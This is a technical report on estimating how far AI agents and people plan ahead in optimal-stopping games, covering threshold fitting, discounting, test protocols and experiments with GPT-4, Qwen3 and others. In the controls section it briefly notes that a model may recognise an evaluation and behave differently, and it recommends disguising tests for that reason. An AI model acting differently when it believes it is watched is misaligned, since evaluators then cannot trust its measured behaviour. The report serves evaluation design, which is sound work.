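Results also depend on what the agent expects to learn by opening a box. Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, study boxes that may reveal only part of the prize's value. They warn that estimates of search costs and preferences are highly sensitive to the usual assumption that opening a box reveals everything. In their model, a box that costs 10 to open and holds 0 or 100 with equal probability can have any index from 40, if opening it reveals nothing, to 80, if opening it reveals the prize exactly. An agent that leaves this box closed because it already has a 60 may therefore have stopped too early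 or at the right time, depending on what it expected opening the box to reveal.

### What brings lookahead back

Weitzman cautioned that his rule "does not readily generalize". It leaves out features such as binding deadlines, missing recall and learning about related distributions. Lookahead matters in Moser's game because the game has a deadline and no recall.

Learning can have the same effect even with recall. Suppose a flat hunter who already has a 60 considers searching in a new town, where each viewing costs 11. The town is equally likely to be bad, in which case every flat scores 10, or good, in which case half the flats score 50 and half score 100. The first viewing has a one in four chance of gaining 40 points, which is worth 10 on average, so a one-step agent stays away. But if the first flat scores 50, the hunter learns that the town is good, and a second viewing is then worth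 20, for a net gain of 9. There is a one in four chance of this, so it adds 2.25 to the value of the first viewing, bringing it to 12.25, which is more than the cost. An agent has to look two viewings ahead to see that a 50 is valuable as information, even though the hunter already has a better flat.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a program that samples answers from a language model, scores each one, and decides whether another is worth the extra computation. If the distribution of scores were known, the program could use a simple formula like the flat hunter's. But it has to learn the distribution afresh for each question, so the best rule depends on how many samples remain and favors continuing when many do. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that simple reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning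 rules, so an unknown distribution does not always make the problem this hard.

Boxes that open only after others require lookahead more directly. Suppose an empty box costs 5 to open and gives access to a second box, which also costs 5 and holds 100 with a probability of one half. An agent that looks one box ahead sees a cost of 5 and no prize, so it never starts. An agent that looks two ahead sees a plan worth 40. Each empty box added at the front raises the lookahead needed by one, and a chain of up to nine boxes is still worth opening. A tester could lengthen the chain until the agent refuses to start. Unlike the thresholds in Moser's game, this test separates horizons of eight and nine as well as it separates horizons of one and two. But an agent might treat the whole chain as a single purchase, which takes only one step of lookahead.

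Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Markovian Pandora's box*, solve a harder version, in which each prize also carries information about the next. A box's index then depends on the boxes behind it, and they calculate it from the last box backwards. This is practical when the paths through the boxes branch but never rejoin. If they can rejoin, even guaranteeing 99.97% of the best payoff is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. A tester who builds a large task of that kind may have no perfect plan to compare the agent with.

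Investments that pay off later also require lookahead. Suppose each box holds 100 with a probability of one fifth and is otherwise empty, the supply is endless, and opening a box costs 10. Before searching, the agent can buy a tool for 15 that reduces the cost to 5 per box. The search takes five boxes on average, so the tool saves 25 on average and is worth buying. An agent that looks four boxes ahead expects it to save only 14.76 and declines, while one that looks five ahead buys it. An agent with unlimited lookahead would also decline if its discount factor were below about 0.83 per box, so refusing the tool can be a sign of impatience rather than short lookahead.

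A large commitment is not always a sign of foresight. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an oil company can explore in up to three stages. Each stage costs 10 to inspect and yields 100 or nothing with equal probability, and the company keeps only the best result. The company must also pay for access. Bought in advance, access costs 10 for one stage, 25 for two or 45 for all three, and the company can pay to extend it later.

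When the company should stop depends on which stages it has already paid for. Suppose its best result after the second stage is worth 70. If it has already paid for the third stage, its threshold is 80 and it should continue. If access would cost another 10, its threshold is 60 and it should stop. One index per stage is therefore no longer enough, and the company has to plan its access and its search together. Its best plan is still to pay for only one stage at the start, even though it expects to explore 1.75 stages on average. This plan is worth 52.5, compared with 42.5 for paying for two stages at the start and 25 for three. An agent that looked only one stage ahead would make the same initial payment.

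## From choices to a horizon estimate: fitting, rival explanations and controls

To estimate an agent's lookahead, a tester first estimates the agent's thresholds from its choices, then considers what could have produced those thresholds, since short lookahead is only one possibility. All figures below for Moser's game are original calculations.

### Fitting a threshold at each position

If the agent were perfectly consistent, the tester could infer that its threshold at each position lies between the highest offer it declined there and the lowest it accepted. Most agents are less consistent, and might accept an offer of 0.61 in one game and decline 0.65 at the same position in another.

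The usual remedy is to assume that the agent compares each offer with its threshold plus a random error. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the probability of accepting an offer x is

P(accept x) = Φ((x − t)/s),

where t is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The agent accepts an offer equal to its threshold half the time. With t = 0.625 and s = 0.05, it accepts a 0.675 about 84% of the time. The tester then finds the values of t and s that make the recorded choices most probable.

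*Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* uses this formula to estimate when animals are satisfied with the reward they have collected in a packing task. The fit failed when the animals always stopped after one item. Testers will have the same problem with an AI agent that accepts every first offer, because those choices give only an upper bound on its threshold.

Occasional blunders also distort the fit. Under the formula, an agent with t = 0.625 and s = 0.05 would decline a value of 0.95 about once in 25 billion decisions. If a language model misreads one prompt and does this, fitting the formula to that choice would require a much larger s or a different threshold. It is safer to include in the model of the agent a small probability, such as 2%, of choosing at random.

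Estimates of late thresholds are also prone to selection bias. Suppose an agent looks two offers ahead, but all its thresholds are 0.1 higher than usual in half its games and 0.1 lower in the other half. It reaches the ninth of ten random offers about 13 times as often in the high-threshold games. Most of the choices the tester sees at that offer therefore come from those games, and the tester estimates the threshold at about 0.6 when its average across all games is 0.5. The estimated thresholds then fall less towards the deadline than the real ones do. Since flatter thresholds suggest shorter lookahead, the tester may underestimate the agent's horizon. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* (Sin, Seon and colleagues, 2021) simulated this bias for human players and found that it could explain part, but not all, of the flatness in their thresholds.

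The tester can avoid most of the bias by planting early offers so low that the agent declines them even in its least choosy games. This also saves time, because when offers are random, an agent with an early threshold of 0.625 reaches the ninth offer in only about 2% of games. But a long run of low offers might convince the agent that the offers are worse than it was told. Two-offer games avoid this problem and pose the same decision to a perfect planner, though not necessarily to other agents. Sin and colleagues found that people held out for more at the second-to-last offer when the game had started with more offers.

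### Six explanations for the same choice

Suppose the fitted threshold at the first of ten offers is 0.625. A perfectly patient agent that looks two offers ahead would have this threshold. So would an agent that plans over the whole game and discounts by 10% per offer (g = 0.90). An agent that plans over the whole game without discounting, but counts each further offer it sees as a loss of 0.07, would have a threshold of 0.623, which is practically the same.

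These agents calculate their thresholds differently. If t(k) is the threshold with k offers still to come, and t(0) = 0, the discounting agent uses

t(k+1) = g × (1 + t(k)²)/2,

and the agent with a waiting cost c uses

t(k+1) = (1 + t(k)²)/2 − c.

The two-step agent uses Moser's values but never goes beyond V(2). The table also includes an agent that plans perfectly but wrongly believes that offers range only from 0 to 0.735, and one that follows a fixed rule of thumb, accepting anything above 0.625 until the last offer, which it has to take.

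| Agent | 9 offers to come | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks two offers ahead | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| Full lookahead, g = 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.613 | 0.582 | 0.541 | 0.450 |
| Full lookahead, waiting cost 0.07 | 0.623 | 0.604 | 0.566 | 0.522 | 0.430 |
| Full lookahead, expects offers up to 0.735 | 0.625 | 0.570 | 0.511 | 0.459 | 0.368 |
| Fixed rule of thumb | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

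Testers can't distinguish these agents by their responses to first offers, however many they collect, but the agents' thresholds diverge near the deadline. The two-step agent and the fixed rule differ only when exactly one offer is left. A test that omits that decision can't distinguish an agent with some foresight from one that has none and applies a threshold it learned elsewhere.

Risk aversion explains a low first threshold less well than it seems to. A risk-averse agent dislikes gambling on later offers, which lowers its thresholds, but with nine offers to come the gamble is fairly safe because at least one of them will probably be good. For example, an agent that values every doubling of the payoff equally is considerably risk-averse. Its threshold is 0.37 with one offer to come, compared with 0.50 for a risk-neutral agent, but 0.83 with nine to come, compared with 0.85. Risk aversion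 of this kind therefore makes thresholds fall more steeply as offers run out, and it can't by itself explain a first threshold of 0.625.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same agent. An agent that looks three offers ahead and has a discount factor g of 0.94 starts at 0.625 too, with thresholds of 0.574 and 0.470 at the last two real decisions. If the tester is sure that only lookahead and discounting are at work, the threshold with one offer left gives the discount factor, because it is g/2 for any agent that looks ahead at all. The early thresholds then give the lookahead. If a waiting cost is also possible, a threshold of 0.45 with one offer left could result from g = 0.90 or a cost of 0.05, and the tester needs the rest of the schedule to tell which.

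Changing the payoffs often separates rival explanations faster than collecting more choices. If the tester adds 1 to every offer, so that offers range from 1 to 2, the two-step agent and the agent with a waiting cost add 1 to their thresholds. The discounting agent now loses 10% of a larger sum with each delay, so its first threshold is only 1.435, compared with about 1.62 for the others. With the original offers, allowing recall and charging nothing for looking separates the two-step agent from the other two, because only the discounting agent and the agent with a waiting cost still stop at about 0.63.

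To compare the explanations, the tester fits each model to all positions at once and scores it on how probable it makes the choices, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Van de Wouw, McKay and Furl (2024), in *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions*, did this for people choosing a phone contract from a sequence of prices. They first simulated choices from five models with known settings and checked whether fitting recovered them. They dropped two models that did badly on this check and kept three: a cut-off rule like the one for the secretary problem, a model with a cost of looking, and a model in which people are pessimistic about the prices to come.

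In one pilot study, the cost model and the pessimism model fitted equally well on average. Each participant completed only five searches, which seems too few to separate explanations this similar. A good score also means only that a model fits better than the others in the comparison, so some model will score best even if the tester left out the true explanation.

### Why a discount factor can't be read from choices alone

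Economists face the same difficulty when they study decisions such as when to replace a machine or default on a mortgage. John Rust showed in 1994 that, in the standard models, economists can't infer the discount factor from choices without further assumptions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that once the discount factor, the distribution of the random errors and the value of one reference option are fixed, exactly one set of payoffs for the other options fits the data. So a different discount factor can fit the same choices equally well if the payoffs change too.

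A simplified form of the equation that Daljord, Nekipelov and Park (2019), in *A Simple and Robust Estimator for Discount Factors*, use for stopping problems shows why. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that the agent continues, u the immediate benefit of continuing (negative if continuing is unpleasant), and F the expected value of the decisions that follow. Then

L = u + g × F.

The economist can observe L and calculate F from how often the agent stops in the next period, but does not know u or the discount factor g. Suppose L is 1.0 in one period and 0.6 in a later one, while F is 2.0 and then 1.5. A discount factor of zero fits if u is 1.0 and then 0.6, a factor of 0.5 fits if u is 0 and then −0.15, and a factor of 0.8 fits if u is −0.6 both times.

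An agent with g = 0 doesn't care about the future, but with suitable tastes it can make the same choices as any far-sighted agent. In Moser's game, it would match a perfect planner if declining gave it an immediate satisfaction worth 0.850 with nine offers to come, 0.836 with eight, and so on. Such tastes are absurd, but the choices alone can't rule them out.

Magnac and Thesmar point out that a known final date doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the economist also has to assume something about the payoffs. Bajari, Chu and colleagues, in *Identification and semiparametric estimation of a finite horizon dynamic discrete choice model*, give conditions under which time preferences can be inferred from choices when stopping ends the task. The main condition, as Daljord and colleagues explain, is that the immediate payoff of continuing stays the same over time. In the illustration, only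 g = 0.8 gives the same u in both periods. This discount factor equals the change in L divided by the change in F, or 0.4/0.5.

This formula also shows where to collect data. If F barely changes between two periods, the estimate divides by a number close to zero, and small errors in the choices produce large errors in g. In Moser's game, the continuation value falls by only 0.013 between nine and eight offers to come, but by 0.125 between two and one. The last few decisions therefore provide most of the information about discounting, but none about long lookahead.

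Constant payoffs don't guarantee a single discount factor in every task. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) construct a case where the same choices fit discount factors of both 0.34 and 0.95. The same weak response can come from an agent that cares little about the future and faces a large change in its prospects, or from one that cares a lot but faces a small change. They show that this ambiguity disappears in stopping problems where stopping is final, provided the continuation value varies enough. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead assumes a general shape for the payoffs.

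Someone testing an AI agent has an advantage over an economist because the tester can set and change the payoffs. But the points are the agent's real payoffs only if the agent is trying to maximise points. A language model trained to give quick answers may tend to finish early, as if waiting lost it points. These economic models also assume that the agent looks all the way ahead, so estimating how far it looks ahead adds another unknown.

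### When a short horizon is the better policy

A correct estimate of short lookahead doesn't show that the agent is unable to look further. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that learn a model of the world from limited data and then plan as if that model were exact. They found that planning with a discount factor lower than the true one often earns more reward, even when that reward is discounted at the true rate.

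Their explanation is overfitting, where a method with too much freedom fits the accidents of a small sample. When rewards are known, an agent that plans with g = 0 has only one candidate for the best policy (barring ties), which is to take the highest immediate reward everywhere. As g rises, more policies could be best, depending on how the world works. With ten situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best when g is close enough to 1, and an agent with little data can easily pick the wrong one.

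Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss that has two parts. One part comes from ignoring later rewards and shrinks as g approaches its true value. The other comes from errors in the learned model, and it grows with g but shrinks as the agent collects more data. In general, some intermediate g balances the two, and the balance shifts toward a longer horizon with more data.

They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten situations, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned each world from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions. The best discount factor for planning rose with the number of runs, but on average it stayed below 0.65. That corresponds to a horizon of about three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor. They found a similar pattern in a search program that had an accurate model of its task but could sample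 only a limited number of possible futures. Its best search depth was intermediate and increased with the number of samples.

The same thing can happen in Moser's game. Suppose an agent doesn't know the distribution and has seen three practice offers, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.98. It assumes that these are the only possible values and are equally likely. If it plans over all ten offers, it expects to see another 0.98, so its first threshold is 0.968, and it averages 0.796 on offers that are actually uniform. If it looks only two offers ahead with the same mistaken belief, its first threshold is 0.767 and it averages 0.851. This sample is unlucky because its top value is unusually high, but looking further ahead makes the agent rely on that value more.

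A capable agent that distrusts its own model of the task may have good reason to act short-sightedly. Telling the agent the distribution of offers reduces this problem if the agent believes it. The tester can also vary the number of practice offers. If the fitted horizon grows as the agent sees more of them, uncertainty about the task is a more likely explanation for the short-sighted choices than a fixed limit on lookahead.

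### Controls for language models

A tester can check whether a language model is reciting the 37% rule by keeping the setting of the secretary problem and changing the payoffs so that the rule is wrong.

Suppose 100 applicants have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent learns only whether each applicant is the best so far, but it receives the value of the applicant it hires, whether or not that applicant is the best of all. If it skips the first r of n applicants and then takes the next record, or the last applicant if no record appears, its average payoff is

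½ × (1 + r/(r+1) − r/n).

The expected payoff is highest when the agent skips the first r = √n − 1 applicants. With 100 applicants, the agent should skip 9, for an average of 0.905. An agent that applies the memorized 37% rule skips 37 and averages 0.802. A few sequences with a record between positions 10 and 37 are enough to distinguish the two cutoffs. A model might have learned this variant too, so the tester should use several payoff schemes, including some with irregular offer distributions and no published solution.

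Moving the deadline tests whether the agent uses the number of offers left. If the tester shortens the game from ten offers to four, a patient agent with full lookahead lowers its first threshold from 0.850 to 0.695. The far-sighted agent with g = 0.90 lowers its threshold from 0.625 to 0.582, while the two-step agent stays at 0.625. The tester can also announce midway that the game will end early. An agent that works back from the deadline would adjust at once, whereas one that follows a memorised schedule for ten offers would adjust slowly.

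A model with access to code can solve Moser's game in a few lines. This counts as lookahead, because all the later offers affect the choice, but the lookahead belongs to the model and its tools together. The tester should therefore run the game with tools on and off. A first threshold of 0.85 with tools and 0.625 without them would suggest that the model can plan that far ahead but doesn't do so without tools. A model that can write out its reasoning can also reach 0.85 without tools, through nine rounds of simple arithmetic, so the tester can also vary the space allowed for reasoning. The choice of setting depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to know how a deployed agent behaves should test it with the tools it will have.

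Copying people is harder to detect because human choices are often close to optimal. The best test is a case where people are known to deviate from the optimum, such as their higher thresholds at the second-to-last offer of longer games. If a model's threshold shifts in the same direction, it may be reproducing human choices from its training data, though it might instead share whatever causes the shift in people.

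The wording of the prompt can also change the result. A model told that it is helping a busy customer may accept early because the customer would want that, so the tester would be measuring impatience that comes from the role. To check for this, the tester can present the same offers and payoffs as flats, job candidates, bids for surplus equipment, or bare numbers, and vary the role the prompt assigns. If the thresholds change with the story, no single threshold gives the agent's horizon, and the tester should report the range.

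Disguising the test with a story also makes the model less likely to recognise it and behave differently as a result. The most convincing disguise is ordinary work, such as a purchasing task in which supplier quotes expire one by one. Such tasks are harder to control, and some researchers instead compare moments when an agent has spent equally long on its work, as in a time-matched contrast used on retrieval agents. If a model looks far ahead in an obvious puzzle but not in the purchasing task, the puzzle result is a poor guide to its behaviour at work.

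The tester can also ask for the lowest offer the agent would accept at each point. This gives the threshold directly, whereas a single choice shows only whether the agent would accept that offer. But the agent may not act on the threshold it states, and the question itself may prompt it to calculate. The tester should therefore ask in separate runs and compare the answers with actual choices. If a model states the correct threshold of 0.85 when asked but accepts an offer of 0.70 at the same point in the task, it knows the solution and doesn't apply it.

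### A short protocol

The steps below combine these checks for a tester who wants to measure horizons of up to ten offers.

1. Simulate every rival agent on the planned offers, fit all the models to the simulated choices, and change the design if the fits confuse one agent with another.
2. Use a game of eleven offers, since a ten-offer game cannot separate h = 9 from h = 10. Tell the agent the distribution, the number of offers, the payoff and the lack of recall, and check that it can repeat them.
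3. Choose first offers close to the midpoint between the thresholds to be separated, and mix these games with others in which all offers are random, so that the agent doesn't notice a pattern.
4. Collect decisions with two offers and one offer left, using both planted low offers and short games.
5. Repeat a smaller set of games with 1 added to every offer, with recall, with a moved deadline, with different stories, and with tools on and off. Ask for thresholds directly in separate runs.
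6. Fit the models to all the choices together, and report every combination of lookahead, discounting and waiting cost that fits about equally well.

The number of trials in step 3 depends on the agent's noise. The next table, an original calculation, gives the number of first-offer decisions needed for a 95% chance of picking the right one of two horizons. It assumes that each decision has an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation s, and that the tester knows the agent is patient and one of the two horizons is correct.

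| Comparison | Gap between thresholds | Offers at the midpoint, s = 0.05 | Offers at the midpoint, s = 0.10 | Random offers, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2 or h = 3 | 0.070 | 9 | about 35 | about 60 |
| h = 9 or h = 10 | 0.011 | about 330 | about 1,340 | about 2,350 |

For h = 2 and h = 3, the midpoint between the two thresholds is an offer of 0.66. An agent with h = 2 accepts it 76% of the time and an agent with h = 3 accepts it 24% of the time, so the majority of nine decisions usually identifies the right horizon. For h = 9 and h = 10, the midpoint is about 0.855, and the two agents accept it 54% and 46% of the time, so they are harder to tell apart. Telling two agents apart with random offers takes roughly seven times as many decisions as with midpoint offers, because most random offers are far from both thresholds.

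These counts are minimums because repeating one prompt to a language model doesn't produce independent errors. At the least random sampling settings, the model may give the same answer every time. The tester therefore has to vary the wording and the offers slightly, which makes each decision a little less informative.

For most purposes, the difference between nine and ten offers isn't worth hundreds of trials. With s = 0.05, an agent's response to a single first offer of 0.74 is enough to tell h = 2 from h = 10 correctly 99% of the time. Ruling out rival explanations can take more trials. For example, it takes about 105 well-chosen decisions, each made with one offer left, to tell the agent with g = 0.90 from the one with a waiting cost of 0.07. If the tester adds 1 to every offer, the response to one well-chosen first offer is enough to tell them apart correctly 97% of the time.

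## People and language models in controlled stopping tasks

Researchers have studied human play in stopping games since the 1960s, which makes people the obvious comparison for AI agents. People often play almost optimally, but the experiments suggest that they rely on simple rules and experience rather than working backward from the deadline.

### How people learn to stop

Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning When to Stop Searching*, put a version of the secretary problem online, where 6,537 people played 48,336 games. Each player had 7 or 15 boxes of money to open one at a time and won only by stopping at the box with the most. The number of boxes and the distribution of amounts stayed the same from game to game. Players weren't told the distribution, but they saw the actual amounts, not just ranks, so they could gradually learn what counted as a large sum.

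A perfect player who knows the distribution wins 62.2% of the 7-box games and 59.9% of the 15-box games. A perfect player who sees only ranks wins about 41% and 39%. People won less often than the ranks-only player in their first game, reached that level by about the second, and ended up within five to ten percentage points of the maximum. Their win rate rose by about 25 points over the first ten games, although they earned nothing for winning. The improvement looked much the same among those who played at least seven games, which suggests that it didn't arise just because better players kept going.

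Goldstein and colleagues fitted several models to the choices to see what had changed. In the first game, a model in which players ignored the amounts fit best. By the third game, the best fit came from a model with a separate threshold for each box, and after four games the estimated thresholds in the 7-box version were close to optimal. The optimal threshold for the first of seven boxes is the 88th percentile of the amounts, whereas a player who looked only two boxes ahead would use the 69th. Taken at face value, the estimated thresholds would suggest that people look ahead to the last box.

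Goldstein and colleagues thought it unlikely that players calculated such thresholds, and one of their results suggests that players learned by trial and error. Players who searched too long in their first game but won anyway were less willing to stop in their second game than players who had made the same mistake and lost. The difference had disappeared by the fifth game. A player who worked back from the last box would have no reason to respond to luck in this way.

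### A straight line instead of a calculation

*A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* (Baumann, Singmann and colleagues, 2020) used a task closer to Moser's game, because people earned more for any better option, not only for the best. Each of the 129 participants bought 200 plane tickets. For each ticket, they saw up to ten prices, one at a time, and couldn't return to an earlier one. Prices followed a normal distribution with a mean of $180 and a standard deviation of $20, which participants learned beforehand.

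Participants earned only 6% less than a perfect planner would have. On average they stopped slightly too soon, at position 4.7 instead of 5.2, but they accepted too many tickets early in the sequence and too few from the seventh ticket on. At the ninth ticket they accepted 28% of the time, while the best policy would accept 50% of the time.

Short lookahead can't explain why people are too choosy at the ninth ticket. With one ticket left, any agent that looks ahead at all should accept a price below $180, the average price of the last ticket. People accept only 28% of ninth tickets, which corresponds to a threshold of about $168. Impatience would make people accept higher prices instead. Part of the gap may come from selection bias, since choosy people reach the ninth ticket more often.

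Baumann and colleagues found that a straight line described the thresholds well. Their linear model, which had a starting threshold, a constant change per ticket and some randomness, fitted almost exactly as well as a model with a separately estimated threshold at each position. A model that shifted and tilted the curve of optimal thresholds fitted clearly worse. In further experiments, the linear model also described choices when low prices were common or rare, and choices in a real-world problem.

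A linear rule requires no backward induction, and it costs surprisingly little. Take Moser's ten-offer game and an agent whose threshold is 0.87 for the first offer and falls by 0.04 each time, to 0.55 for the ninth. By an original calculation, this agent averages 0.858, more than 99% of the 0.861 that a perfect planner earns. A tester who measured only its first threshold would credit it with full lookahead. Moving the deadline would expose the rule if the agent kept lowering its threshold by 0.04 per offer in a game of four or thirty offers. (People might adjust the slope, of course, which would take some awareness of the deadline but still no backward induction.)

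### Asking people for their thresholds

People may not use thresholds at all, and researchers may see them only because threshold models fit the choices. Bugbee and Gonzalez (2025), in *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*, tested this by asking some participants to state their thresholds. The 143 participants played 50 games of ten boxes each and earned a bonus whenever they picked the highest value. One group chose without stating a threshold. Before each box opened, a second group had to state the lowest value they would accept, but they could then ignore it. A third group also stated thresholds, which were binding.

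| Group | Picked the best box | Boxes opened on average |
|---|---|---|
| No stated threshold | 46% | 5.1 |
| Binding threshold | 38% | 3.6 |
| Non-binding threshold | 34% | 3.2 |

A perfect player would have opened 5.9 boxes on average. Stating a threshold made people stop earlier and make worse choices. Their stated thresholds did not change significantly with the position of the box or with practice, even though their choices improved.

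People who were free to ignore their thresholds followed them for only 21% of boxes. For 56% of boxes, they passed even though the value met the threshold. Passing was sometimes sensible, because a box worth less than an earlier one can't be the best, even if it meets the threshold. People were right 40% of the time when they departed from their thresholds, compared with 18% when they followed them.

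Bugbee and Gonzalez had predicted much of this with a simulated player that never computes the value of future boxes. It stores each past decision with the box's value, the number of boxes left and the eventual result. When it sees a new box, it compares how well selecting and passing turned out in similar situations. Before seeing the new data, they predicted that this player would do best without stated thresholds and would follow non-binding thresholds about 26% of the time. An agent with enough practice could therefore stop well from memory alone, so a tester who wants to measure planning should limit practice or change the task between games.

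Singmann, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Full-Information Optimal-Stopping Problems* that giving people the optimal policy did not improve their performance. People can therefore fall short of the best policy for reasons other than being unable to work it out.

### The crystal game

*The Art of Knowing When to Stop* (Zhang and Zhao, 2024) reports an early direct comparison of people and language models. It uses a game that Zhao, Vélez and Griffiths had already tested on 210 people. A player starts with six crystals of equal value and has ten steps. On each step, the player can extract points from a crystal without using it up, or try to fuse two crystals. Fusing earns no immediate points, but with probability p it produces a new crystal worth w times the more valuable of the two.

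The best strategy is to fuse for a while and then extract from the best crystal until the end. Let a = p(w − 1), the average proportional gain from one attempt at fusion. Suppose m steps remain, including the present one. Extracting on all of them yields m times the value of the best crystal. Fusing once and then extracting yields (m − 1)(1 + a) times that value on average. Fusing is at least as good when

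m ≥ 1 + 1/a.

With an 80% chance of success and a value multiplier of 3, a is 1.6 and the right-hand side is 1.625, so the player should fuse for nine steps and extract only on the last. With an 80% chance and a multiplier of 1.5, or a 20% chance and a multiplier of 3, a is 0.4 and the player should fuse seven times. With a 20% chance and a multiplier of 1.5, fusing would be worthwhile only if at least 11 steps remained, so the player should never fuse in a ten-step game.

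Zhang and Zhao gave the game to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows the most common switch points. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the average earnings from GPT-4's switch point relative to those from the best one, assuming the switch point is the number of fusions before the first extraction.

| Chance and multiplier | Best | People | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4's share of the best payoff |
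|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 3 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 11% |
| 80%, 1.5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 85% |
| 20%, 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 95% |
| 20%, 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 81% |

Only 32% of people switched at the best point in the first condition and 18% in the last, although it was the most common choice in both. About 80% switched only once per game. GPT-3.5 often went back and forth between fusing and extracting, and in the second condition it switched once in only 14% of its games.

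GPT-4 switched at step 5 or 6 in all four conditions, which was too early in three and too late in the fourth. A short horizon can't produce this pattern. In the second and third conditions, fusing is worthwhile for an agent that looks at least three steps beyond the current one, and such an agent continues to step 7. An agent that looks less far ahead never starts fusing. In the last condition, fusing loses points even for an agent that considers the whole game, so no horizon explains why GPT-4 fused five times.

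Impatience doesn't explain GPT-4's choices either. A far-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.8 per step would switch at step 5 in the second and third conditions, but at step 9 in the first and step 0 in the last. A rule of fusing for about half the game, regardless of the numbers, describes GPT-4's choices better than any combination of lookahead and patience.

The models appear to have played only seven games per condition, and the prompt told them to answer with only a move, which left no room for written reasoning. Zhang and Zhao also tried prompts that gave the formula and an example of optimal play. These results are hard to interpret because the printed prompt for the formula condition sets the right-hand side of the inequality to 9, the number of the switching step, instead of 1.625. A model that followed this literally would fuse only twice, because it would stop once fewer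 than nine steps remained. The example labelled optimal also stops after eight fusions, which earns 23% less on average than stopping after nine.

Models did better when the prompt also explained the reasoning. But this prompt told them to fuse on steps 1 to 9, so they may just have followed instructions. Over the seven games, the models tended to start near the best switch point and drift away from it, while people moved towards it.

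These results are out of date as a measure of current abilities because the models date from 2023 and 2024. A current model that reasons before answering could probably derive the inequality itself, but it is unclear whether it would then act on it. No study appears to have given a frontier model of 2025 or 2026 a secretary problem and then moved the deadline, although the experiment would be cheap.

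Even the human evidence on deadlines is limited. Goldstein and colleagues gave each player games of only one length. *A Hierarchical Cognitive Threshold Model of Human Decision Making* covers problems of different lengths, but describes each person by a bias away from the optimal thresholds, which it associates with willingness to take risks.

### Checking before committing

Studies of newer models test other parts of the skill, such as deciding whether more information is worth a smaller reward. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a variant of Pandora's box to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One of three boxes holds a prize of 1. The model can either check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a known factor g between 0 and 1, or commit to a box, which ends the game. The researchers ran 100 games, varying g and each box's probability of holding the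 prize, and compared the model's actions with those of a reference policy.

| Setting | Matches the reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |
| Probabilities given, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Probabilities given, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because a model that doesn't know which box is more likely can match the policy only by luck. With the same information, written reasoning raised the match rate from 20% to 94%.

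The task requires little foresight. With only three boxes, an agent that looks one check ahead would nearly always make the same first choice as a perfect planner. The rule Ding and colleagues describe as optimal is even simpler. It commits when the most likely box has a probability above g and otherwise checks that box. This rule isn't always best. If g is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, the rule checks first, which is worth about 0.36, while committing at once is worth 0.45. The rewards are therefore better evidence of good play than the match rates, and they show a large gain from reasoning too.

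The same model did worse when it had to judge the odds itself. In a trivia task with 1,000 questions, it could answer each one from memory or first look up a document for a reduced reward. Without reasoning, it looked up a document 98% of the time, regardless of the size of the reduction. With reasoning, it did so 61% of the time but still adjusted only weakly to the size of the reduction. Giving it a corrected estimate of its own chance of being right raised the average reward slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

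In a third task, the model wrote code to read a data file of unknown format. It could test its guesses about the format or run the code straight away, and each action reduced the reward. The untrained model always began with a test, even when testing reduced the reward by a lot compared with running the code. A version that Ding and colleagues trained on the discounted reward did the same. When they supplied estimates of the likely format, the model varied its first action according to how much each option reduced the reward. The constant testing was a habit that persisted when these reductions changed, though an observer could easily have mistaken it for caution or patience.

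### Deciding when to guess

In the card game Eleusis, a secret rule determines which cards a player may add to a line, and the player has to discover the rule by trying cards. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, had 12 models each play 78 rounds of up to 30 turns, across 26 rules. On every turn, the model played a card, stated its current theory and its confidence, and chose whether to make a formal guess. A correct guess ended the round with a score of 31 minus the number of turns used, less 2 points for each earlier wrong guess.

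Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with an average of 17.0, followed by the open-weight Kimi K2 with 16.2. GPT-5.2 eventually found the rule in 95% of rounds, more than any other model, but scored only around 15 because it waited an average of 3.5 turns to commit after it had the right rule. It made 0.28 wrong guesses per round. Most of the other models waited a turn or less and made more wrong guesses.

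Louapre calculates that a model should guess once it is 67% sure. Guessing now instead of next turn saves one point if the theory is right and costs two if it is wrong, so the chance p has to satisfy p > 2(1 − p). But this compares guessing now with waiting only a single turn. If the model would otherwise wait n turns, a correct guess saves n points, and guessing is worthwhile when

p > 2/(n + 2).

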